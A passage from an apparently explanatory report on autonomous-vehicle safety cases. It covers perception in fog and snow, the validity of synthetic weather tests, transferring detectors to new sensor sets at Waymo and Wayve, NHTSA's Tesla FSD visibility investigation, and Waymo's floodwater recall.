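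RAF, the group's own method, estimates how reliable each part of the image is and suppresses the unreliable parts. The group trained it with images labelled as clean or fully blocked. L4DR with RAF scored 80.4 with clear images and 59.0 with fully blocked images, the same as without a camera. No weighting of pixels could close that gap, because a blocked image contains no information about the cars. When the network learned the weighting from its detection errors alone, the overall score was lower than with no weighting.

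The scores cover only ordinary cars, within about 6 metres to either side of the vehicle's centre line and up to 72 metres ahead. They are weak evidence about pedestrians, who reflect fewer laser pulses. RAF's training also included blocked images, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a kind of weather left out of its training.

### More snow and better detection

*Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five lidar detectors on road recordings from Michigan's Upper Peninsula, which has very heavy snowfall. The detectors had been trained only in clear weather, but they found cars more accurately as the snowfall increased. The same trend appeared in Canadian recordings from a different lidar, after the detectors had been adapted to it.

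Yang and Bos then filtered the falling flakes out of the data. This improved accuracy in the Michigan recordings by an average of 6.7%, so the flakes did reduce accuracy, but the trend remained. The likely reason is that cars in heavier snow returned more laser points, with a correlation of 0.82 between snowfall and points per car, even though the cars were not significantly closer to the lidar. Snow that settles on a car makes the car bigger and scatters light in all directions, whereas smooth paint reflects much of the light away from the lidar.

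The result comes from comparing lighter and heavier snow, so it doesn't show that lidar works better in snow than in clear weather. In *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), scores fell from clear weather to light snowfall and again to heavy snowfall. The result also doesn't extend to pedestrians, because snow doesn't build up on them overnight, and Yang and Bos leave them for future work.

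A table of detection accuracy by weather can be misleading. If a safety case reports that detection is as good in heavy snow as in light snow, the detector may be robust, or the cars in the heavy-snow data may have been easier to detect. An assessor would need the number of laser points per object as well as the accuracy. Yang and Bos also warn about a figure from Sun and colleagues, who reported that heavy snow reduced vehicle detection by up to 50%. That analysis pooled data sets from different lidars, so some of the fall may come from the sensors.

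The choice of recordings can also hide signal loss. *Robust Single Object Tracking in LiDAR Point Clouds under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2025) removed from its test in real snow every frame in which the target had fewer than 10 laser points. This is reasonable for comparing tracking algorithms, but a safety case that used such a test would leave out the hardest cases, in which snow or distance had left the least signal.

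### Whether synthetic weather predicts real weather

Developers use synthetic weather because real recordings are scarce. The survey *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes Foggy Cityscapes, a set of over 20,000 street images with artificial fog. Another set, Foggy Driving, contains 101 real images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026). That is far too few to tell whether a detector misses 0.2% or 2% of pedestrians.

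Synthetic tests have also become broader. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier benchmark with 27 types of corruption, including weather, sensor noise and misaligned sensors. But a synthetic test only covers the effects its designers included. *FogDrive* (2026) simulates three densities of fog for cameras and lidar but deliberately leaves radar unchanged, so a method that relies on radar will look robust in that test even if it isn't robust on the road.

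Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of synthetic and real corruptions in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They took many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images, and tested them both on images with 15 synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, a set of real street images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night. If synthetic tests are useful, the models that do well on the synthetic images should also do well on the real ones.

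| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for comparing models. That may be true for a researcher choosing between networks, but it's much too strong for a safety case about fog. Models' results in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation between them in real fog (the square of the correlation). Synthetic frost, which overlays a picture of frost on the image, predicted results in real fog better than synthetic fog did. This is probably because some models are better in most conditions, so a high correlation needn't mean that the simulation reproduces the weather correctly. Comparing synthetic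 fog with clear-weather accuracy as a predictor of results in real fog would show how much the synthetic test adds.

Even a perfect correlation between results in synthetic and real fog would not be enough for a safety case, which needs the miss rate itself. Suppose three detectors miss 1%, 2% and 3% of pedestrians in synthetic fog and 5%, 10% and 15% in real fog. The correlation is 1, and the synthetic test identifies the best detector, but it understates each miss rate by a factor of five.

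The synthetic fog in that study came from general-purpose image filters that don't take distance into account. Mohamed and Huang's simulation accounts for distance using the fog equation above. People preferred its images to those of an established method in 93% of 440 comparisons, but realistic-looking images don't necessarily prepare a detector for real fog. When Mohamed and Huang trained a detector on synthetic fog and then on real fog with the default settings, the synthetic stage made it perform worse in real fog. With a learning rate ten times higher, the synthetic stage improved the score by up to 0.0117 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with training on real fog alone. This gain may be due to chance, because they used a single random seed and a test set of only about 170 images.

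A better comparison would keep the road and the objects the same. The developer could place cars and pedestrian dummies at measured distances, then record them on a clear day and again in real fog, measuring the visibility with an instrument. The developer would then add synthetic fog of the same visibility to the clear recording and run the same detector on both foggy versions. If the detector missed 4% of the dummies at 40 metres in synthetic fog but 15% in real fog, the simulation would be too optimistic at that distance, even if it ranked different detectors correctly.

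She would have to repeat this for each sensor and several detectors, on days that differed in visibility and that she had not used to adjust the simulation. Some existing data sets come close to this design. ACDC includes images of similar places in different conditions, and CADC+, which Yang and Bos cite, pairs clear and snowy lidar recordings. If the simulation matched the real miss rates at 50, 100 and 200 metres of visibility, an assessor would have reason to accept its results at 150 metres, but not for snow or for fog thicker than any in the comparison.

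## Moving a driving system to new sensors: Waymo and Wayve

A new camera or lidar permanently changes the data a driving system receives, whereas fog changes it for a few hours. Developers replace sensors when cheaper or better ones appear or when they want to use a different vehicle. According to Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, each new vehicle platform has historically required extensive engineering, data collection, retraining and validation. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, and Wayve, a British company that licenses driving software to carmakers, both claim to need much less. A safety case for the new vehicle has to establish which of the earlier results still apply.

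### What changes in the data

A lidar's beams fan out vertically. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and 50 metres away spans about 2 degrees of that fan, so about ten beams hit her if they are 0.2 degrees apart, but only five if they are 0.4 degrees apart. A network trained on data from the finer lidar might then detect her as something smaller or partly hidden. *GBlobs*, a 2025 study of lidar detectors, notes that differences in beam count and vertical field of view lead to very different numbers of points per scan, and found that detectors were biased towards the sampling pattern of their training data.

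Cameras differ in similar ways. A higher resolution puts more pixels on the same pedestrian, while a wider lens puts fewer. Sensors also differ in their noise. If an old lidar produced false points around reflective signs, the network may have learned to ignore points there, and it could then ignore real points there from a better lidar. Timing matters because the software combines data from several sensors. If a camera records 50 milliseconds after the lidar, a car crossing at 15 metres per second has moved 0.75 metres in between. The developer also has to calibrate each sensor, which means measuring where it sits and which way it points. An error of half a degree in direction shifts an object 50 metres away by 0.44 metres.

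These changes are a particular problem for the causal argument because, in perception, it relies on P(X | Y), the way pedestrians produce images, staying stable. A new sensor changes that mechanism directly, whereas a new city does not. A feature can therefore be a true effect of the pedestrian and work in every city and season, but still fail when the developer moves the camera.

One remedy is to vary the sensor during training. *PSA-SSL* (2025) describes a method that converts lidar scans to other beam patterns and trains the network on them, so that it learns features that do not depend on one lidar. Like other data augmentation, this covers only the differences that developers choose to simulate.

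### A taxi's detector on a bus

Tanaka, Tan and Yamashita (2025), in *Domain Adaptation for Different Sensor Configurations in 3D Object Detection*, measured the loss with real lidar data from a taxi and a bus. The taxi has a 128-beam lidar on top and several 16-beam lidars around it. The bus has 40-beam and 64-beam lidars at the front, rear and front corners, because a single roof lidar would leave large blind spots beside it. They collected about 21,000 frames with the taxi and 13,000 with the bus in the same region of Japan, and used the same labelling rules for both.

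The table gives average precision on the bus's data, overall and for three of the five classes.

| Training data | Overall | Cars | Buses | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi only | 53.1 | 72.0 | 36.4 | 65.0 |
| Taxi, then 10% of the bus data | 61.8 | 73.7 | 70.9 | 64.5 |
| Taxi, then all the bus data | 64.6 | 74.6 | 82.1 | 64.6 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 75.0 | 86.6 | 63.9 |
| Both together, then some layers on bus data | 65.6 | 75.5 | 89.5 | 62.6 |

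A detector trained only on the bus data scored 62.0 overall, 8.9 points more than the taxi detector. Training with a tenth of the bus data, fewer than 1,300 labelled frames, closed almost all of that gap. This is good evidence that developers can reuse most of their old training data.

Part of the loss may have come from the taxi recordings having too few useful examples of buses, rather than from the change in sensors. The loss was largest for buses, and the taxi detector scored only 49.7 on them even with the taxi's own sensors. Adding the bus recordings raised that score to 66.4.

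The overall score also improved while the pedestrian score, which matters more for safety, fell. On the bus's data, the taxi detector scored 65.0 for pedestrians, while the version with the best overall score reached 62.6. On the taxi's data, the overall score rose from 58.6 to 64.7 after joint training and fine-tuning, but the pedestrian score fell from 67.6 to 65.0. These differences in pedestrian scores are small and could be chance, but an assessor should ask for the pedestrian figures before accepting that a detector has "adapted".

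Adaptation also needed reliable labels. When Tanaka and colleagues used a larger model to label the bus data, the taxi detector's overall score fell from 53.1 to 52.0 and its pedestrian score from 65.0 to 58.6. A fleet that collects thousands of hours of data with new sensors still needs good labels before it can use that data for training.

### Cameras half a metre lower

Embacher, Holtz and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz isolated the effect of camera position in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025). In the CARLA simulator, they put two sets of six cameras on the same vehicle, one positioned as on a typical SUV and the other as on a small car. The cameras in the small-car set were closer together and 50 cm lower, but otherwise identical. Both sets recorded the same traffic at the same moment.

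Camera height matters because a network can estimate distance from the angle between the horizon and the point where an object touches the road. For a camera at height h and an object at distance d, that angle is roughly h/d radians. If a network learned this rule with a camera at 1.5 metres and then received images from one at 1 metre, its distance estimates would be too long. A car 20 metres ahead would appear at an angle of 1/20, which the old rule converts to 30 metres. A real network also uses other cues, such as the car's size, so its error would probably be smaller.

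Embacher and colleagues trained six detectors on the SUV images and tested them on the small car's. As a possible remedy, they also used software to build a three-dimensional model of each recorded scene and generate the images that the lower cameras would have taken, then trained the detectors on those images instead.

| Tested on the small car's cameras | Trained on small-car images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on converted SUV images |
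|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer, average precision | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| StreamPETR, average precision | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| BEVDet, average precision | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| Mean of all six, average precision | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 |
| Mean of all six, position error | 0.60 m | 0.94 m | 0.68 m |

Converting the images closed more than half of the average gap, but it barely helped BEVDet. With an SUV's cameras, StreamPETR scored 57.5, close to BEVFormer's 63.3, but it did far worse than BEVFormer after the move. A detector's accuracy on its old sensors is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on new ones.

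Embacher and colleagues attribute BEVFormer's robustness to its design. It keeps a fixed grid of points around the vehicle and uses the known camera positions to find each point in the images, so it has less to learn about where the cameras are. If they are right, the robustness came from supplying the camera geometry directly, without any training for invariance. But DETR3D also uses the camera positions and lost 16.4 points, so supplying the geometry is not enough by itself.

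### Whether a scene description protects prediction and planning

In a modular system, prediction and planning receive a list of road users with their positions and speeds, not pixels or laser points. If the new perception software produces the same kind of list, it seems that prediction and planning should work as before and their old test results should still apply.

This holds only if the errors in the list also stay the same. As with fog, prediction relies on an estimate of the scene whose quality depends on the sensors. In the Mercedes-Benz experiment, position errors rose by 0.34 metres on average. That figure covers only objects that the detectors found, and a pedestrian they miss would be absent from the list.

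Small position errors can become large speed errors. Suppose the software estimates a pedestrian's speed from two positions half a second apart, with independent errors. If the typical error along her path is 0.2 metres, the typical speed error is √2 × 0.2 / 0.5, or about 0.6 metres per second. If the position error doubles to 0.4 metres, the speed error rises to about 1.1 metres per second. That is close to walking pace, so she can appear to have started crossing when she is still waiting at the kerb. Real software smooths over more than two positions, which reduces the error but delays the response when she does start walking.

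Better sensors can also cause problems. A lidar with a longer range adds distant road users to the prediction model's input, and most of them have no influence on the vehicle. Roelofs and colleagues found that removing such road users changed predictions, so adding them may change predictions too.

Tanaka and colleagues' results give some support to the idea of a protective boundary inside the detector. Their best version kept the detector's final part, which turns internal features into labelled boxes, unchanged during the last stage of training. But that part had already been trained on data from both vehicles, so the result does not show that a final part trained only on taxi data would have worked on the bus.

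The boundary is still useful because it makes the later parts of the system easier to test. The developer can measure the new sensors' misses, position errors and delays, add similar errors to stored scenes, and rerun prediction and planning. If the vehicle still brakes in time, most of the old evidence about the planner still applies. An end-to-end model may not output a complete list of detected objects that the developer could alter this way, so the developer would have to retest the whole model, from sensor data to steering.

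### Waymo's fifth and sixth generations

Waymo changed its hardware much more than either experiment did. Waymo (2020) describes the fifth generation as having one 360-degree lidar system, four short-range lidars around the vehicle, several groups of cameras and imaging radars, but gives no camera count. The counts for that generation come from Electrek, which gives 29 cameras, as does 9to5Google's *Waymo’s 6th-generation hardware has a ‘significantly reduced cost’*. Waymo (2024) lists the sixth generation's sensors.

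| | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 (implied by Electrek's 42% fall in the total) | 6 |
| Stated range | lidar over 300 m, cameras over 500 m | up to 500 m for the whole set |
| Vehicle | Jaguar I-PACE | Ojai first, with the Hyundai IONIQ 5 also named |

Waymo (2026) also reports new 17-megapixel cameras, a lidar that illuminates the scene and processes its data differently, and new radar algorithms. Nearly every property described above therefore changed at once, along with the vehicle's shape. Mud on one of 13 cameras also probably blocks a larger share of the vehicle's view than mud on one of 29. Waymo says that each camera has a cleaning system and that lidar and radar can fill in for a blocked camera. These safeguards need testing, because Park and colleagues' networks did worse with a useless image from a blocked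 camera than with no image.

Waymo says it first tested individual components and then the whole system, on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads. By August 2024, the sixth generation had driven thousands of miles on roads and millions in simulation. Waymo wrote then that data from earlier hardware "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" its models, and that simulation results suggested the sixth generation would reach driverless operation "in about half the time". In February 2026, Waymo announced the start of driverless operation of the Ojai, first for employees and their guests and later for the public.

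These posts let an outsider check what the sensors are and roughly when each stage began. They do not give the number of miles saved, the pass marks for moving from one stage to the next, or any comparison of the two generations on the same scenes. Electrek describes the system as "now validated for driverless operations across multiple cities", but Waymo did the validation itself, and its announcement includes no test results.

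The reuse claim matters a lot because serious crashes are rare. If a vehicle drives n miles without a certain event, the 95% upper limit on the event's rate is about 3/n per mile. Showing that an event occurs less than once in a million miles takes about 3 million miles without one. Waymo reports nearly 200 million driverless miles, all on earlier hardware. If an event had never happened in those miles, and the record applied fully to the new sensors, the limit would be about one in 67 million miles. With only 5,000 event-free miles on the new hardware, and no earlier record to draw on, the limit would be about one in 1,700 miles.

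A developer should not have to start again from zero, but an assessor needs a number rather than the word "drastically". Waymo could provide one by recording the same streets with both sensor sets at once, as the Mercedes-Benz group did in simulation. Suppose the vehicles pass 10,000 pedestrians. Both sets miss 8 of them, the old set alone misses another 12, and the new set alone misses another 7. The new set then misses 15 in total and the old set 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the assessor can also examine the 7 pedestrians that only the new set missed. If 5 of them are children standing where a removed camera used to point, the old evidence does not cover that hazard, regardless of the totals.

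Waymo says it can swap components of the sixth-generation system to suit local conditions, for instance by changing the sensor cleaning in colder places. The safety case would therefore have to state which version produced each result.

### Wayve's single driver

Wayve trains one end-to-end model on data from many countries and vehicles, then adapts it where necessary. The company describes the model as "agnostic to vehicle platforms and sensor configurations", according to The Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026).

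Wayve's most specific figures date from March 2025. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's latest data makes the case for generalizable AI driving* that 500 hours of US data collected over eight weeks brought the model close to its UK performance. On a new vehicle, 100 hours of data from that vehicle gave an eightfold improvement. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* adds that US performance improved fivefold after the first 100 hours, and cites a 40-fold improvement after 400 more.

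Neither article defines the measure behind these multiples. An eightfold improvement could mean that safety drivers on the new vehicle intervene every 16 kilometres instead of every 2, or every 4,000 instead of every 500. Only the second would be close to driverless use, and even one intervention every 4,000 kilometres would be far too many for a vehicle without a supervisor. EV Magazine also mentions rising pass rates in tests away from the road, but doesn't say whether the model controlled the vehicle in them. This matters because Wang and colleagues found that open-loop tests, in which the model doesn't control the vehicle, predict driving poorly.

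A new vehicle also differs in size, steering and brakes, so the eightfold gain does not show how much of the problem came from the sensors.

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports a broader test. One model drove under supervision in 90 cities in 90 days, for over 10,000 hours, without retraining. Wayve's fleet had never been to 62% of the cities, but only 14% (about 13 cities) were absent from all of Wayve's data. The post shows that the model could drive in these places with a person ready to take over, but it gives no rate of interventions or failures, so readers can't tell how often the model needed that person. The test covered new places, and the post gives no separate result for new sensors. Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, an investor in Wayve, now puts the number of cities above 500, but this figure has the same limits as evidence.

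Training on many sensor sets is a reasonable strategy, but variety alone does not guarantee a good result on a particular vehicle. Tanaka and colleagues improved the overall score on both vehicles by training on data from both. But they cite an earlier study in which one detector trained on four public data sets did worse on each of them than detectors trained on that data set alone. On Waymo's data, the score fell from 40.2 to 6.4. The data sets differed in labelling rules and location as well as lidar, which may explain much of the fall.

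Wayve also uses generated video to cover more vehicles. Automotive World reports that Wayve trained its GAIA-2 model on recordings from cars and vans with different sensor arrangements and frame rates. The later GAIA-3 offers "embodiment transfer for consistent evaluation across different vehicle rigs", according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. This could let an assessor compare two camera sets on the same scene, but the assessor would first need evidence that results on generated images match results on real ones. In the Mercedes-Benz experiment, detectors trained on converted images still scored 7.8 points lower than those trained on original images from the new position.

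Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, in Ford Mustang Mach-E cars with a safety driver at the wheel. They were authorised to run 15 supervised vehicles and had no date for driverless service, according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*. Two days earlier, the safety driver had briefly taken over at a junction near Big Ben during a demonstration. One takeover is little evidence of how often they are needed, and the supervised start is meant to catch such cases.

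Wayve plans to use the Nissan Leaf in Tokyo, which will change the car, the city and the traffic at the same time, and probably the cameras' positions too. If the Leaf does badly, the cause will be hard to identify. Driving it in London first would separate the effect of the car from the effect of the city.

### What carries over to the new safety case

"The test results came from other sensors" is an undercutting defeater. How much it weakens the evidence depends on the part of the case.

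| Part of the safety case | After a change of sensors |
|---|---|
| List of hazards on the road | Carries over, with additions such as new blind spots |
| Data on how people behave in traffic | Carries over within the same ODD |
| Distance at which the system must detect a pedestrian | Carries over only if the vehicle brakes as before |
| Detection rates, position errors and delays | The developer must measure them again |
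| Simulated scenarios | The scenarios carry over, but the sensor simulation needs new validation |
| Prediction and planning results | Carry over if the old tests covered the new sensors' errors |
| Alarm limits of runtime monitors | The developer must set and test them again |
| Crash record of the old fleet | Supports claims about shared software and methods, but not about what the new sensors detect |

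Faults in shared parts carry over too. Waymo's recall over flooded roads covered vehicles of both generations.

A claim that the model relies on causal features would help most with prediction. Suppose the developer has good evidence that the model predicts a cyclist's path from her speed, her heading and the road layout, and ignores the bus shelter behind her. The way these features affect her path does not depend on the sensors, so the developer only has to show that the new sensors measure them at least as well as the old ones, over the same range of situations. Without that evidence, the model might be using some irrelevant detail in the list of road users, and a new sensor set could change that detail.

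The claim is less useful for perception, because a change of sensors casts doubt on premise 3, that the system still recovers the features from the raw data. A developer who knows that the old network relied on a pedestrian's outline knows what to test with the new lidar, but not whether the lidar will return enough points from a pedestrian at 50 metres to show that outline.

The evidence for the claim may not hold after retraining either, as Jost and colleagues showed with five versions of one prediction model. A developer who retrained a network for new sensors would have to repeat the tests for shortcuts.

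Mixing old and new data can create a shortcut. If a developer's winter recordings all come from the new cameras and the summer recordings all come from the old ones, the network can use the camera's noise pattern to infer the season, much as the X-ray network identified the hospital. It might then predict fewer cyclists in images from the new cameras, even in July. Recording some summer traffic with the new cameras and some winter traffic with the old ones would break that correlation.

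## Tesla in poor visibility and Waymo on flooded roads: two US defect cases

A developer who cannot show that perception works in dense fog can make a weaker claim, that the vehicle will recognise the fog and respond safely. This claim requires a runtime monitor, which checks during driving whether the system's inputs or outputs are still reliable, and a suitable response when the monitor raises an alarm. Two US cases concern the monitor and the response respectively. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating crashes in which Tesla cars apparently warned their drivers too late, or not at all, that the cameras' view had become too poor. Waymo has recalled its driverless taxis because they could detect floodwater, slow down and then drive into it.

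### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so it is a driver assistance system rather than an automated driving system (ADS). NHTSA is investigating whether cars that customers already own have a defect, and its findings will not determine whether any driverless vehicle gets approval. The investigation is useful for an ADS safety case because it provides evidence of how one monitor performed in real traffic.

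FSD relies only on cameras. When Tesla began removing radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to recognise when the cameras' view has become too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of this function on 17 October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The evaluation covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

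On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The new investigation, EA26002, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). This is the number of cars equipped with FSD, whether or not their drivers use it.

By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. NHTSA says the data "raise concerns", which is weaker than a finding that the cars have a defect.

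The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. The count also omits failures that drivers correct, such as when the monitor misses a fog bank but the driver notices it and brakes in time. It therefore cannot show how often the monitor fails. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many times FSD encountered such conditions.

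### What "three of nine" means

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

In its own analysis of the nine crashes, Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. An earlier alert can still come too late, so the update would not necessarily have prevented those three crashes. Even Tesla does not claim that it would have affected the other six.

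The nine crashes are all cases in which the old system had already failed, so the share the update would catch does not measure how often the updated monitor works overall. Suppose the old monitor gave a timely warning in 900 of 1,000 dangerous situations, and the update would catch a third of the remaining 100. The success rate would rise from 90% to 93%. If the old monitor had given a timely warning in only 100 of the 1,000, the same improvement would raise the rate from 10% to 40%. The one-third figure is also uncertain because there are so few crashes. Even if the nine were a random sample of the old monitor's failures, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 70%.

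Tesla made a stronger claim about glare on an earnings call in April 2025, saying that a new "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the performance loss glare causes. The name suggests that the network receives the camera's raw readings before ordinary image processing discards some of the detail. If so, the method could recover contrast that the processing had removed. It could not recover detail where the sun had already pushed pixels to their maximum value or where dust blocked the camera's view.

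### What a runtime monitor has to show

At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 60 metres of visibility, a car covers the visible distance in two seconds. If it can brake at 7 m/s², which is realistic on a dry road, it needs 64 metres to stop. It would therefore hit a stationary car even if it began braking the moment that car came into view. If the driver took 1.5 seconds to react, it would hit the stationary car at about 26 m/s.

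An alarm that depends on the system losing track of the car ahead would therefore come too late. The monitor has to react to the fog itself, before there is anything in it to hit. The distance from the obstacle at which the process has to start is

d = v · (t₁ + t₂) + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t₁ the time the monitor needs to detect the fog and sound the alarm, t₂ the driver's reaction time, and a the braking deceleration. If t₁ is one second and t₂ is two seconds, d is 154 metres. The monitor has to start detecting the poor visibility 94 metres, or about three seconds, before the obstacle comes into view.

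A late alarm is often harmless. If the car ahead is moving at 20 m/s, the gap closes at only 10 m/s, and the same reaction times and braking need about 37 metres, well within the 60 metres of visibility. Thousands of uneventful drives in fog are therefore weak evidence that the alarm would come in time for a stopped car.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July with 24 requests, asks for most of the quantities in this calculation. Tesla must report how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it first comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert and to hand over control. Tesla must also report the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare.

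The detection rate has to take this timing into account. An alarm half a second before impact counts as a success in an ordinary tally, but the driver can do almost nothing with it. A more useful measure is

timely detection rate = dangerous situations with an alarm in time ÷ all dangerous situations

A monitor could raise an alarm in every one of 100 crashes and still score zero on this measure.

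A developer could easily raise the rate by making the monitor more sensitive, but that would also cause more false alarms. Suppose a fleet drives for a million minutes, and visibility is dangerously poor in 1,000 of them. One setting catches 900 of these but gives a false alarm in 1% of the other minutes, or 9,990 times. Only about one alarm in twelve is then genuine, and drivers may learn to ignore them. A less sensitive setting gives a false alarm in 0.1% of the other minutes, so about 41% of its alarms are genuine, but it misses 300 dangerous minutes instead of 100.

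NHTSA asks Tesla for the counts needed to calculate these rates for two versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It also asks how many training and test examples contained fog, glare or airborne dust. Separately, it asks about updates meant to reduce false alarms and the unnecessary braking they cause, including whether these updates made the monitor miss more real cases.

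Even a timely alert helps only if the driver notices it. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the reason, which may have been a good one, such as too many false alarms. But a driver looking away from the screen can miss a silent message that a chime would have alerted her to.

When an ADS is driving, the vehicle itself has to respond. In 60 metres of visibility on a dry road, a system that starts braking half a second after an obstacle comes into view can stop in time from about 26 m/s. A human driver with a two-second reaction time would have to drive at 18 m/s or less. The ADS could therefore slow down to match the visibility without warning anyone. A false alarm then delays the trip or, if the vehicle stops on a fast road, creates a new hazard.

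A monitor is more useful when the system has another sensor to fall back on. RAF, Park and colleagues' method for suppressing unreliable parts of the camera image, is in effect a monitor inside the detector. When weather blocked the whole image, detection with RAF was as accurate as with lidar and radar alone, but the test did not measure warning time. FSD has no lidar or radar, so it can fall back only on the driver.

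The driver may not be available either. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a Californian freeway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver reportedly told investigators he had been asleep with FSD switched on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active at impact, and nothing so far shows that poor visibility played a part.

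### Tesla's answers and the state of the investigation

In the July letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla for messages and test records related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted in an earlier response. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title alone proves little, because the document could describe a few cases in which radar helped or a general weakness of the cameras.

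Other requests concern what Tesla tells its customers. NHTSA lists, among other examples, a post by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". He was replying to a claim that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA asks whether such statements match what the system has achieved in tests. Drivers who believe them have less reason to slow down or take over when visibility falls.

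NHTSA also counts a crash if FSD was active at any time in the 15 seconds before it began, so a crash stays in the investigation even if the system hands back control one second before impact.

Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, NHTSA postponed eight of them to 23 September, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). These include the answers on individual crashes, updates to the system, photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and false alarms. The answers on warning times, detection distances and the two versions of the monitor were still due in August.

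Both dates have passed, but no public version of Tesla's answers seems to have appeared, and one may never appear. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that Tesla requested confidential treatment for an entire response in the earlier phase of the investigation, so there was no public version. Digital Trends still described EA26002 as ongoing in October 2026. NHTSA also plans to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. People assessing other systems can use NHTSA's questions, but they cannot yet use Tesla's figures as a benchmark.

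### Waymo's vehicles slow down and enter the water

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in San Antonio, Texas, came to a stretch of road where the floodwater was too deep to cross. The speed limit was 40 miles per hour (64 km/h), according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The taxi slowed but did not stop. It drove into the water and the flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was injured.

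Waymo reported a safety recall to NHTSA on 1 May. It covers 3,791 vehicles with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system, according to NHTSA (2026). A recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road, because the company can correct the defect with new software. Fox Business mentions an estimated defect rate of 100%, which presumably means that all the recalled vehicles had the faulty software, not that all of them would drive into a flood.

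NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on higher-speed roads, the vehicle may slow but not stop "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane". The system therefore detected the hazard but failed in deciding how to respond.

Slowing down was plausibly a compromise between the risk of driving into deep water and the risk of stopping, although this is only an inference. Most water on roads is shallow, and slowing down is the right response to a large puddle. On a fast road, a vehicle that stops may be hit from behind.

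Whether the compromise is reasonable depends on how likely the water is to be deep. Suppose one in ten of the lanes the system marks as "potentially untraversable" has deep water, and driving into deep water always causes a serious accident. If stopping causes an equally serious accident once in 1,000 times, entering the water is 100 times as dangerous as stopping. The vehicle should then stop, even though the water is shallow in nine cases out of ten. Slowing down helps in those nine cases, but it does not prevent a strong current from carrying the vehicle away in the tenth.

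The recall covers both generations, although their sensors differ considerably. A better lidar could not have solved the problem if the planner still continued slowly after the lidar detected floodwater.

### Restricting the operational design domain

While it worked on the software, Waymo limited its vehicles' access to higher-speed roads where flash floods might occur and changed its operations during intense rain, according to a company statement quoted by Transport Topics. It also updated its maps. The permanent software remedy was still under development in mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Waymo recalls 3,791 robotaxis after a vehicle drove into a flooded road* (2026).

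These measures narrow the ODD, so the developer no longer claims in the safety case that the vehicle drives safely on certain roads in certain weather. The San Antonio flood is a rebutting defeater for the old claim, because the vehicle did not respond safely. It is no longer a reason to doubt the narrower claim, provided that the vehicles stay off those roads in that weather.

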